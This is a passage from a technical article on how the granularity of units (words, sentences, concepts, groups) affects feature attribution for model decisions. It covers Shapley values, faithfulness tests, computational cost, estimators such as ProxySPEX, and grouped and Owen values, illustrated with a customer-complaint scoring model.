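# Granularity in feature attribution: explaining model decisions with concepts nobody measured

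## Features, concepts and proxies

Feature attribution explains a single output of a machine-learning model by splitting the input into parts and giving each part a number for its contribution to that output. The size of the parts, called their granularity, is a choice, since a text can be split into words, sentences or paragraphs, and an image into pixels or regions. People who ask for an explanation usually want a reason, but many of the reasons they have in mind do not correspond to any particular part of the input.

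Suppose a company uses a model to decide which customer complaints its staff answer first. The model takes in a complaint of 400 words in 20 sentences and returns an urgency score between 0 and 100. One complaint scores 80, and a manager asks whether the score went up because the customer means to leave or because the case is complicated. A word-level explanation gives 400 numbers, with a fair amount of credit for "refund", a little for "eleven" and next to none for "the". The manager is asking about intent and complexity, which are concepts, or properties that a person would name as a reason. Both are unmeasured because the company's data have columns for the date, the product and the text, but not for either concept.

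### Dividing the credit

Here, a feature is a part of the input that someone can keep, remove or change directly, such as a word, sentence, pixel or table column. Measuring a feature's contribution requires knowing what the model would output without it, but most models do not accept inputs with missing features. Removal-based methods therefore need a value function v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present.

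*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three of the rules used to fill in absent features. The simplest replaces every absent feature with a fixed reference value, such as zero or a blank. The second uses values from other examples in the data and averages the outputs. The third averages only over examples that share the features still present. This keeps the inputs realistic, but it requires estimates that are hard to make when there are many features. The two averaging rules agree only if the features are statistically independent, so they give different results for the words of a complaint, which depend on one another.

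Given a value function, the best-known way to share out the credit is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games. The players join a team one at a time in random order, and each receives the average of what the team gains when that player arrives. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, called it a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For feature i among a set N of n features, the formula is

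$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what feature i adds to the set S. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Take a complaint of two words, "Cancel immediately". Say the model outputs 10 for an empty message, 40 for "cancel" alone, 20 for "immediately" alone and 80 for both. With two features each of the two possible orders has weight 1/2, so

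$$\phi_{\text{cancel}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-20) = 45$$

$$\phi_{\text{immediately}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20-10) + \tfrac{1}{2}(80-40) = 25$$

The credits add up to 70, the difference in score between the empty message and the full one. The words add 30 and 10 points on their own. The remaining 30 points appear only when the words occur together, and the Shapley value splits them evenly.

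No other rule meets all four of these conditions: the credits sum to the total, interchangeable features get equal credit, a feature that never changes anything gets none, and the credits for a sum of two games are the sums of the credits. This uniqueness is the method's main attraction. But the method requires a lot of computation, because the number of subsets in the formula doubles with each added feature.

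The uniqueness also holds only for a given value function. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with a model that multiplies its two inputs, evaluated at (1, 1). Against a reference of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. Against a reference of (1, 0), the second feature gets all the credit because the first has not changed. Such differences help explain a finding by Krishna and colleagues, which Sarpong and Commey cite, that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5 across six attribution methods and four tasks. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the features in the same order of importance.

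### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

An explanation is faithful to the extent that it accurately describes what drives the model's output, and plausible to the extent that people find it convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) illustrates the difference with a text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then explains another model's decisions. Its explanations will sound right because it learned to write like people do, but nothing ties them to the other model's computation. The paper argues that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. If the complaints model gives high scores to long messages, the explanation "this customer is about to leave" would satisfy the manager but lead the manager to fix the wrong problem.

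American lenders who turn down an applicant for consumer credit must state the principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rules requires that these "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", which makes faithfulness a legal requirement. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) use the notices sent to rejected applicants to ask how anyone would check whether the stated reasons are faithful.

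Nobody can look up the true reasons for a model's output, so explanations are checked indirectly. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's score after deleting the features that the explanation ranks highest, and a large fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall after deleting all the other features, and a small fall is better. A related measure, infidelity, is the squared gap between the change that the explanation's credits predict when the input is perturbed and the change that occurs. Shanklin and colleagues proved that the three measures can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example is a model with four features and a full score of 20, and they calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency using each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

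| Explanation | Credit for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Deleting feature 1 alone lowers the model's score by 12 points, deleting feature 2 alone lowers it by 3, and so on. Explanation A matches the effect of every single-feature deletion exactly, so it ranks first on infidelity. But features 1 and 2 alone produce a score of only 1, so A ranks last on sufficiency. Each explanation ranks first on one test. A reader can take the same list of credits as a prediction of what each deletion would do, as a set of features the output depends on, or as a set that is enough to support the output, and the tests check different readings. Shanklin and colleagues do not attribute the disagreement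 to measurement error, and they think the choice of test has to depend on how the explanation will be used. That seems right at least for this example, where more data would not make the rankings agree.

Removal tests also have the same problem as the value function. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports that the ranking of attribution methods on two common tests, which delete or insert features in order of importance, depends heavily on what replaces the missing features.

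A different approach leaves the input alone and builds a substitute model that has to reproduce the original model's output from the explanation alone. The smaller the error, the more faithful the explanation. In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a study of image models, Kumar and Ahuja (2025) insist that the substitute be simple because it stands in for the reasoning a human reader would have to do. A complicated substitute may recover the output from an explanation that no reader could use. They tested existing measures and their own by putting random concepts into explanations, which should lower the faithfulness scores. Only their own measure, which uses a linear substitute, passed. By that measure, many visually compelling explanations were unfaithful.

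The remaining approach compares the explanation with causal effects. In a counterfactual version of the complaint, one concept is changed and whatever does not depend on it stays the same. The difference between the model's outputs on the two versions is the causal concept effect for that complaint. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) scores explanation methods by how closely their numbers match these effects and whether they rank the concepts correctly. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) applies the same idea to the reasons language models give for their own answers, which are faithful if they often mention concepts with large effects and seldom mention those with negligible effects.

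These approaches have not converged. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, notes that conclusions can vary across tasks and models and treats validation as an open problem. "Faithful" in a research result therefore means faithful by a particular test, so it matters which test was used.

### Why a concept is more than a large feature

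Toker and colleagues define concepts as high-level properties that a text can convey explicitly or implicitly. The definition needs to cover implicit concepts because a customer can hint at an intent to leave without using any word for leaving, as in "After eleven years I am starting to look at what your competitors charge." Adding up the scores of the words that express the intent would miss this hint. Deleting the sentence removes the hint, but also the length of the relationship, a grievance about price and one of the complaint's 20 sentences. If the score then drops, any of these could be the cause. Kumar and Ahuja make the general objection that "it is unclear how to delete a concept". The replacement would have to remove all of that concept and nothing of any other, and the usual replacements don't guarantee this.

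An experiment in *Human-Interpretable Model Explainability on High-Dimensional Data* (de Mijolla, Frye and colleagues, 2020) shows this overlap. It used simple images of a white figure and a classifier that followed a known rule, counting the white pixels in the top half. The same pixels make up a figure's shape and its size, so pixel scores cannot separate the two. The researchers then computed Shapley values for the underlying properties, using a second model that could alter a property and redraw the image. Most of the credit went to vertical position and size, and very little to shape, as the rule implies. Similarly, the words of one angry sentence may carry intent, tone and complexity at once.

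A writer can also convey a concept in several places, and the scores of those places need not add up to the score of the whole concept. In one of Shapley's own examples, a pair of gloves is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing. One player has a left glove and two others have a right glove each. Each owner of a right glove gets 1/6 of a dollar, or 1/3 for the two together, but a single player holding both right gloves would get 1/2. Two sentences that each reveal an intent to leave are like the two right gloves if the model raises its score only when such a sentence appears alongside something else, such as a mention of a large account. Their separate credits then add up to less than the intent would receive as one unit.

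People may also disagree about the value a concept takes in a given case. Two employees will agree on whether the word "cancel" occurs in a complaint, but they may well disagree on whether the customer will leave, or on whether a case with three invoices and one simple mistake counts as complex.

An explanation that mentions an unmeasured concept must therefore use a measured substitute, called a proxy. For the intent to leave, the company could count words like "cancel" and "switch", have an annotator (an employee, a classifier or a language model) label each complaint, or check which customers closed their accounts within a month. These proxies will disagree about a customer who writes "cancel" six times and stays, or a polite one who leaves without saying so. Account closures can also miss customers who intended to leave when they wrote but were persuaded to stay by a quick reply. Such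 errors can make the explanation misdescribe the model even when the attribution is calculated correctly.

Developers can avoid some of this by giving the model internal variables for concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model whose output splits exactly into contributions from known concepts, unknown concepts and a residual that the concepts do not explain. But the known concepts get their meaning from supervision during training, so label quality still matters.

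### Fine, coarse and abstract

Finer units are exactly defined, but they take more model calls to score and more effort to read. *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations* (2020) includes a measure of the reading effort. It converts the absolute values of the credits into shares $P_i$ that sum to 1 and defines an explanation's complexity as their entropy, $-\sum_i P_i \ln P_i$. If all the credit sits on one word, the complexity is 0. Credit spread evenly over 20 sentences gives about 3.0, and over 400 words about 6.0. An explanation that complex may be perfectly faithful and still be too much for its intended reader. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, a survey of methods for language models, point out that this problem is worse for text than for images, because people can grasp a highlighted region of a picture immediately, whereas word scores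 take more effort to read as the text gets longer. They suggest explaining the output through concepts or a summary instead.

Concepts reduce the number of units and come closer to the manager's question, but they rely on a proxy that may be wrong. De Mijolla and colleagues found this problem with handwritten digits, where their learned representation mixed up stroke thickness with hole size and blurred 7s into 9s. They concluded that explanations "are only as good as the chosen semantic representation".

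Larger units do not always need a proxy, however. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses ordinary software to split text at line breaks and sentence ends, then averages the scores of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each sentence. This requires no judgment about what a sentence means. Columns in a table can also be grouped without a proxy. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo merge related columns into factors that a lender can communicate to an applicant, in a procedure that Shanklin and colleagues analyze. For example, several measures of credit history become one factor. To remove a factor, the procedure replaces its values with those of an approved reference applicant, so every value it uses is already in the data.

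A unit's coarseness is how much of the input it covers. A unit is abstract if someone must interpret the input to determine its value. A sentence is coarser than a word but no more abstract. An abstract unit can also be very small. Whether a complaint that opens with "Wonderful" is sarcastic may depend on that one word, but an annotator still has to judge whether the writer meant it.

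## What attribution costs as the number of features grows

An exact Shapley value requires the model's output for every subset of the features, and n features have 2^n subsets. "Cancel immediately" has two words, so it required four outputs. The longer complaint requires 2^20, or 1,048,576, if its 20 sentences are the features, and about 2.6 × 10^120 if its 400 words are, which is more than any computer could ever produce. Splitting the text into 20 times as many units raises the number of outputs to the 20th power.

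### When exact values are within reach

Some models have enough structure to make the subsets unnecessary. A linear regression multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so a feature contributes the same amount whichever others are present. Its Shapley value, measured against a fixed reference input, is

$$\phi_i = w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the weight, $x_i$ the feature's value and $r_i$ its reference value. A logistic regression computes the same kind of weighted sum but then passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. A feature's contribution now depends on where the other features have put the sum, and that can differ for every subset.

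In *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2021) proved that this small change makes exact computation intractable. SHAP is the best-known application of Shapley values to model predictions, and in the version they studied, v(S) is the model's average output given the features in S. They showed that when the features are statistically independent, computing the credits is exactly as hard as computing the model's average output over all inputs. One half of the proof uses the fact that the credits add up to the difference between the output and this average, so subtracting their sum from the output gives the average.

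The other half relies on the fact that the Shapley formula weights a subset only by its size. It is enough to know, for each size k, the total $v_k$ of the value function over all subsets of that size, once with the feature of interest held at its actual value and once with it held at the alternative. For features with two possible values, the proof raises each feature's probability of taking its actual value from p to (p + z)/(1 + z) and computes the model's average output again, written $E_z$. The two quantities satisfy

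$$\sum_{k=0}^{n} z^k v_k = (1+z)^n\, E_z$$

Choosing n + 1 different values of z gives n + 1 linear equations, which are enough to solve for all the totals. A fast way to average the model's output therefore gives a fast way to compute the credits.

Fast algorithms can compute these averages for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and neural networks with sigmoid units, the problem is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Every known method for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. When features depend on each other, even through just one common cause, exact computation is hard even for trivial classifiers. It is also hard when the averages come from the rows of a real data set.

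Those results apply to the rule that fills in absent features from matching examples. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) also analyzes the two simpler rules, which use a fixed reference or values from any example.

| Model | Fixed reference | Values from any example | Values from matching examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, decision trees, tree ensembles that predict a number | Fast | Fast | Fast if the features are independent, otherwise hard |
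| Tree ensembles that classify by voting | Hard | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard | Hard |

A simpler rule thus makes exact computation efficient for trees and linear models but not for neural networks. The two kinds of tree ensemble differ because one of the conditions that define the Shapley value is that a feature's credit in a sum of models equals the sum of its credits in each model. An algorithm can therefore treat each tree separately when the ensemble adds up its trees' outputs, but not when it takes a majority vote. In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) traced the difficulty to width for neural networks whose values are restricted to two levels. Exact computation is efficient if the width is fixed, but it stays hard for wide networks even when they have only a few layers.

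Hardness proofs describe how computation grows in the worst case, so they do not rule out good estimates or brute force on a small problem. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, timed a method that runs a 7-billion-parameter language model 64 times per explanation. Each explanation took 9.5 seconds on one data-center GPU, or about 0.15 seconds a run. At that speed, exact values for the 20 sentences would take about 44 hours. A researcher might accept that for one complaint, but the company could not do it for every complaint.

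### Estimating credits from a sample

The simplest way to estimate attributions is to draw random orders, add the features one at a time in each order, and average what each feature adds. In "Cancel immediately", the word "cancel" adds 30 points if it is added first and 60 if it is added second. The true value is the average, 45, so an estimate from one random order is off by 15 points. With k orders the typical error is 15/√k, so halving the error takes four times as many orders.

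This error matters more for small units because each has less credit. Suppose the longer complaint also scores 70 points more than an empty message. The average credit is 3.5 points per sentence but only 0.175 per word. If a word's contribution varies across orders with a standard deviation of 2 points, sampling 100 orders gives a typical error of 0.2 points, which is more than the average word's credit, and requires about 40,000 model calls. If a sentence's contribution varies five times as much, 100 orders give a typical error of 1 point, compared with an average credit of 3.5, and require about 1,900 calls.

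Regression makes better use of the same calls. The method KernelSHAP fits a linear function g to the outputs for different subsets, requires it to match the model on the empty and the full input, and minimizes

$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} \frac{1}{|S|\,(n-|S|)\binom{n}{|S|}}\,\bigl(v(S)-g(S)\bigr)^2$$

If the sum includes every subset, the coefficients of g are exactly the Shapley values. In practice the method samples subsets, and the estimates improve a great deal if each sampled subset is paired with its complement, the set of features it leaves out. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) explains why. The Shapley value depends only on the differences v(S) − v(complement of S), and pairing lets the regression separate those differences from the rest of the function, which doesn't affect the credits.

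Their own estimator, OddSHAP, fits only the part that matters and includes combinations of several features. They compared it with ten other estimators on eight tasks, allowing about 100 calls per feature, and it had the best average rank. On health data with 79 features, its mean squared error was 0.000058, against 0.00062 for an improved KernelSHAP and 0.0035 for sampling orders. It needs a fairly large number of calls to do this well. The largest task had 101 features, far fewer than the number of words in the complaint.

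Other methods try to identify only the few features that matter, without computing Shapley values. They mask random parts of the input, record the outputs and fit a linear model using the LASSO, which penalizes the size of the coefficients and sets most of them to zero. ContextCite, the 64-run method that Tang and colleagues timed, does this with sentences. Half of the conversations in one of their data sets had 77 sentences or more, so for those conversations the regression had more unknowns than observations. The penalty still makes it possible to get an answer, but only a short list of sentences, which may leave out some that matter.

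Choosing the masks adaptively saves more calls. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) keep a running estimate of each sentence's weight and its uncertainty. At every step they draw a plausible set of weights from that estimate, query the model with only the sentences whose drawn weight is positive, and update the estimate. They tested this on questions about Wikipedia text with 40 calls per explanation. In 78% of cases the top-ranked sentence was one that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer, compared with 68% for SHAP with the same budget. The method needed up to 30% fewer calls than its competitors for similar quality. It can settle on a suboptimal set of sentences if it stops exploring too early, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that methods which sample more broadly may do better when the number of calls matters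 less. They chose sentences over tokens partly because the number of possible subsets grows exponentially with the number of units.

### Searching for the interactions that matter

A linear model gives each word one fixed effect, but in language a word's effect often depends on the words around it. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the film review "Her acting never fails to impress" as its running example. Methods that score single words credit "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment, although the two words are positive only in combination.

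One way to express such effects is the Fourier transform of the value function, which assigns a coefficient F(T) to every set of features T:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S} (-1)^{|S\cap T|}\, v(S)$$

For "Cancel immediately" the four coefficients are 37.5 for the empty set, −22.5 for "cancel", −12.5 for "immediately" and 7.5 for the pair. The score of any version of the message is the sum of these coefficients, after reversing the sign of each one whose set has an odd number of its words in that version. With both words present, the sum is 37.5 + 22.5 + 12.5 + 7.5 = 80. The best linear model has no term for the pair, so it is off by 7.5 points on each of the four scores.

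Kang and colleagues measure an explanation's faithfulness as the share of variation in the model's output across random masks that it predicts. This share, R², is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for an explanation no better than always guessing the average. The linear model of "Cancel immediately" reaches 0.92. Longer texts leave more room for interactions, so a linear model can do much worse on them.

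With 100 words there are about 75 million possible sets of five, too many to test one by one. SPEX relies on sparsity, meaning that almost all the coefficients are close to zero. Its masks are based on error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a garbled message. The mask patterns combine the coefficients into groups, most of which contain at most one large coefficient. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies the words in its set. SPEX then subtracts the interactions it has found and repeats the search on what remains.

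On long inputs, SPEX gave explanations up to 20% more faithful than methods that score features individually. Kang and colleagues also tried it on an altered version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people, so there is no reason to pull the lever. The language model GPT-4o mini answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a joint effect of both occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. SPEX identified only the set of four words, and the researchers supplied the concept that connects them.

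SPEX needs about 20,000 model calls for 100 features. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, cut this by using a second regularity. In the outputs they examined, when a set of words had a large coefficient, so did most of the sets made by dropping one of its words. For the largest coefficients this held more than 80% of the time. Boosted trees, a standard method that adds up many small decision trees, are good at finding such patterns, because a tree that has split on one word can go on to split on a second within the same branch. The procedure has four steps:

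1. Mask the input at random, keeping each word with probability one-half and replacing the others with a placeholder.
2. Query the model on each masked version and record its output.
3. Fit boosted trees that predict the output from the list of words kept. The trees are the "proxy" in the method's name, which has nothing to do with proxies for concepts.
4. Extract the Fourier coefficients from the trees, which takes no further model calls, and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tests, though that is still a lot for a person to read.

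An optional last step re-estimates the selected coefficients from the recorded outputs. A formula then gives any Shapley value or interaction score from the coefficients.

Butler and colleagues used four data sets: film reviews and reading-comprehension passages of 256 to 512 words, Wikipedia questions with 64 to 128 sentences of context, and captioned images with 60 to 85 words and image patches. ProxySPEX was about 15% to 25% more faithful than the LASSO on average, and the LASSO stopped improving as the number of masks grew. On the film reviews and captioned images, ProxySPEX matched the faithfulness of SPEX with about a tenth of the calls. It was only three to five times faster, because fitting the trees also takes time.

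The method can fail when the regularity it relies on does not hold. In a simulation where only sets of five features mattered and none of their subsets did, the trees performed poorly. The coefficients also describe the trees, so they are only as good as the trees' imitation of the model. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProxySHAP, which computes interactions from the trees much faster and so permits deeper trees. It then estimates what the trees missed from the gap between their predictions and the recorded outputs. Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP had lower error than ProxySPEX.

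The correction works best for coarse units. For interactions of up to k features, the bound on its variance grows in proportion to n^(k−1) divided by the number of masks, where n is the number of features. Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 features, and for larger ones only if the number of masks far exceeds n^(k−1). The complaint has only 20 sentences, so it falls under the 30-feature limit when split by sentence. When it is split into its 400 words, n^(k−1) is 160,000 for interactions of up to three words, and with fewer masks than that the correction may add more error than it removes.

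### The bill for one complaint

Butler and colleagues gave ProxySPEX at most 8·n·log₂(n) masks for n features. That limit is about 27,700 masks for the complaint's 400 words (8 × 400 × 8.64) and about 690 for its 20 sentences (8 × 20 × 4.32). The table compares these limits with other budgets and converts them all into time at 0.15 seconds a call.

| Method | Calls for 400 words | Time | Calls for 20 sentences | Time |
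|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one unit at a time | 401 | 1 minute | 21 | 3 seconds |
| ProxySPEX, largest tested budget | 27,700 | 70 minutes | 690 | 1.7 minutes |
| Shapley estimate, 100 calls per unit | 40,000 | 100 minutes | 2,000 | 5 minutes |
| Exact Shapley values | 2.6 × 10^120 | Impossible | 1,048,576 | 44 hours |

Using sentences as features reduces the ProxySPEX budget by a factor of 40. A company that explains 1,000 complaints a day would need one or two GPUs running around the clock instead of about 48. The budget is a rule of thumb from signal processing and doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy for a given text.

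### Errors that more calls do not remove

Fine units also create problems that more computation doesn't fix. One is that words with the same effect share the credit. Suppose ten words in a complaint each signal that the customer is leaving, and any one of them is enough to raise the urgency score by the full 30 points. The Shapley value gives each word 3 points, so none stands out. Removing one word at a time gives each an attribution of zero, because the other nine keep the urgency score up.

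A linear model fitted to random masks does almost as badly. A word makes a difference only when all nine others are masked, which happens in one mask out of 512, so its coefficient is about 0.06 points. If the ten words are split between two sentences and the masks cover whole sentences, each sentence gets 15 points. The choice of value function can spread credit further. If "kind" and "regards" always occur together and the model responds only to "kind", the value function that averages over matching examples gives half the credit to "regards".

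Masked text is also unlike anything the model normally receives. The sentence "After eleven years I am starting to look at what your competitors charge" has 13 words. If each word survives with probability one-half, the whole sentence survives in one mask out of 8,192, or about three of the 27,700. The model would hardly ever see an intention that only the full sentence conveys, and the explanation would mostly describe how the model handles fragments. The usual R² test cannot detect this, since it uses random masks of the same kind. Sampling orders keeps all 13 words in one subset out of 14, because it draws every subset size equally often. Masking by sentence keeps the sentence whole in half of the masks, although the remaining text may still refer to what was removed.

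R² on random masks can also give correctly calculated attributions a low score. Butler and colleagues note that SHAP's R² is below zero for long inputs, which is worse than guessing the average. Shapley values divide a total among features, and they were not designed to predict the output for a message with half its words missing.

Language models add randomness of their own because they usually draw each word of a reply from a probability distribution. A Shapley calculation uses the output for a given subset several times, with plus and minus signs that should cancel. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) showed in *llmSHAP* that if the model generates a new reply each time, these terms may not cancel and the credits may not add up to the total. Storing the first reply for each subset and reusing it guarantees that the credits add up, and requires fewer model calls. The stored reply is still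 one random draw, so a second run can give different credits.

Naudot and colleagues also examined a shortcut that computes Shapley values within a small window and slides the window along the text. For a text of twenty sentences, a window of five needs at most 512 model calls. But the credits may no longer add up to the total effect, and two sentences with identical effects can get different credits because of their positions in the text.

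### Words and sentences compared

Tang and colleagues directly compared words and sentences as units of attribution. Their system, Tokengeist, takes a statement in a language model's reply and traces it back through the earlier turns of the conversation, applying an attribution method at each step. They ran it with each unit on 20 conversations containing 122 such statements and scored, from 0 to 1, how well the recovered links agreed with an annotated record of where the information came from.

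The better unit depended on the attribution method. One method averages the model's attention weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each word draws on earlier words. It scored 0.16 higher with sentences than with words on one data set and 0.13 higher on the other. Attention tends to concentrate on punctuation and common words, and averaging over a sentence evens this out. A second method, which learns how to weight the attention signals, scored 0.11 higher with sentences on one data set and had mixed results on the other. AttnTrace, which repeatedly samples parts of the context, did better with words. On one data set it found 28 percentage points more of the original sources, but it needed so many more model runs that Tang and colleagues considered word units impractical for it.

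This small test measures agreement with annotations produced mostly by language models, not what drove the reply. Still, it counts against the assumption that finer units always require more computation and give more accurate explanations. For two of the three methods, the unit that required less computation was usually also more accurate.

### Doing without masks

Gradient methods avoid the repeated runs. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and one forward and one backward pass through the model show how fast the output changes as each of those numbers changes. This gives scores for all 400 words with about as much computation as a few ordinary calls. But as *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) points out, such a score approximates a word's influence only for infinitesimal changes, and deleting a word is a large change. If the urgency score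 has leveled off near its maximum, slightly changing the numbers for "cancel" has almost no effect, even though removing the word might lower the score considerably. Some methods average the gradient at several points between a blank baseline and the actual input. That captures more of the change, but it again requires choosing a baseline, and the points in between do not correspond to any text.

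*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) adds curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, which can reveal an influence where the gradient is flat. It also tracks how influence flows through the model and measures how much information is lost when it masks a word's representation, so it still uses some masking. It scored higher than competing methods on five faithfulness measures. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) starts from the model's representation of the answer and carries it backward through the layers to the input words. It beat gradient and attention methods across several language models, though some of the older methods were competitive when the answer rested on a single passage. A customer's intent is often spread over a text, so results on dispersed evidence matter more for the complaints model.

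Some of these rankings depend on a flaw in the tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) examines tests that keep or remove each word with a probability equal to its score. A method that assigns higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look more faithful for that reason alone. The paper proposes versions that hold the amount of retained text equal. HETA's main results include two uncorrected tests, so its results on other measures are stronger evidence.

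Gradients also require access to the model's internals, which companies seldom provide when they sell use of a model over the internet. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training a small separate network to pick out the prompt sentences that influenced a given sentence of the reply. The network explains a reply without calling the original model, but training it requires many of that model's replies and has to start again for each new model. The network learns which prompts and replies tend to occur together, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational rather than causal.

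*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) makes a similar trade for numerical data. It fits a substitute whose structure allows exact Shapley values to be computed in a number of passes that grows only linearly with n. The method ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at comparable accuracy. The values are exact for the substitute, and how well they describe the original model depends on how closely the substitute fits it.

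## Grouping features into larger units

Sampling and substitute models reduce the computation needed to score many small features, but having fewer units to score reduces it further. The analyst groups the features and treats each group as one unit, so that its members are either all present or all absent. Scoring the complaint by sentence instead of by word is one example. The analyst can also group sentences into paragraphs, or combine related table columns into a single factor.

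Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, use the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features. With m groups in the set 𝒢, the credit of group A is

$$\phi_A = \sum_{T \subseteq \mathcal{G} \setminus \{A\}} \frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{A\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Here T is a set of other groups, |T| is the number of groups in it, and v(T) is the model's output when all the features in those groups are present. Combining 50 features into five groups reduces the number of subsets from 2^50, or about 1.1 × 10^15, to 2^5, or 32. The groups' Shapley values are exact, so their credits still sum to the total.

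### Grouping first or summing afterwards

An analyst could also score the features one by one and add up the credits within each group, but this can give a different answer. Take a model whose output is 1 if features 1, 2 and 3 are all present and 0 otherwise. Only the last feature to arrive changes the output, and each feature is last in two of the six possible orders. Each therefore gets 1/3, so features 1 and 2 get 2/3 between them. If features 1 and 2 form a group, only two orders remain, and the group arrives last in one of them:

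$$\phi_{\{1,2\}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{1,2,3\}) - v(\{3\})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(0-0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-0) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Feature 3 gets the other half. Grouping lowers the pair's credit here, but it can also raise it. In Shapley's glove example, the two right gloves are credited with a total of 1/3 of a dollar when treated separately and 1/2 when grouped.

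Jullum and colleagues proved that the two procedures agree if the model's output is a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and the groups are statistically independent. A group's credit is then v(A) − v(∅), so five groups need only six outputs. Real data rarely meet these conditions. In simulations with ten features, the gap between the two answers generally grew with the correlation between features. Adding products of two features from different groups to a linear model made little difference. When features are independent, both procedures split the effect of such a product evenly, so the answers differ only if three or more features interact, as in the game above.

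Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer the sum, which takes longer to compute and is not in general a Shapley value of the game between groups. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) adds a practical argument, using the example of a credit model with three features, two of which are the number of payments less than three months late and the number more than three months late. One customer has 40 payments more than three months late and none less than three months late. Either those 40 payments or the third feature would be enough to raise the output from about 0 to about 1, so each gets an attribution of 1/2.

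Now suppose the lender records the same history as the total number of late payments and the number more than three months late. The predictions do not change, but any one of the three features is now enough by itself. Each gets 1/3, so the credits for payment history add up to 2/3 instead of 1/2. The sum therefore depends partly on how the lender records the history. If the two payment columns form a group, the group's credit is 1/2 either way.

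### Dividing a group's credit among its members

The Owen value provides both levels of detail. It first divides the total among the groups, then divides each group's credit among its members. It averages only over orders in which each group's members arrive consecutively. In the three-feature game with features 1 and 2 grouped, four orders qualify: 1-2-3, 2-1-3, 3-1-2 and 3-2-1. Feature 3 is last in two of them, so it gets 1/2. Features 1 and 2 are each last in one, so each gets 1/4, which adds up to the group's 1/2.

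| Grouping | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 together | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 2 and 3 together | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The three features are interchangeable in the model, but they get unequal credit once two of them are grouped. The Owen value guarantees equal credit for interchangeable features only within a group. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a guide to such measures, points out that changing the groups changes the game, so scores from different groupings are not directly comparable. Feature 1's credit can double without any change to the model. A group-based explanation should therefore state the groups used, especially if the person who chose them has an interest in the result.

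The Owen value also needs fewer outputs than Shapley values for single features, because it never combines part of one group with part of another. If the complaint's 20 sentences form four paragraphs of five, the Owen value needs 976 outputs, which take about two and a half minutes instead of 44 hours. Scoring only the four paragraphs needs 16 outputs.

### Choosing the groups

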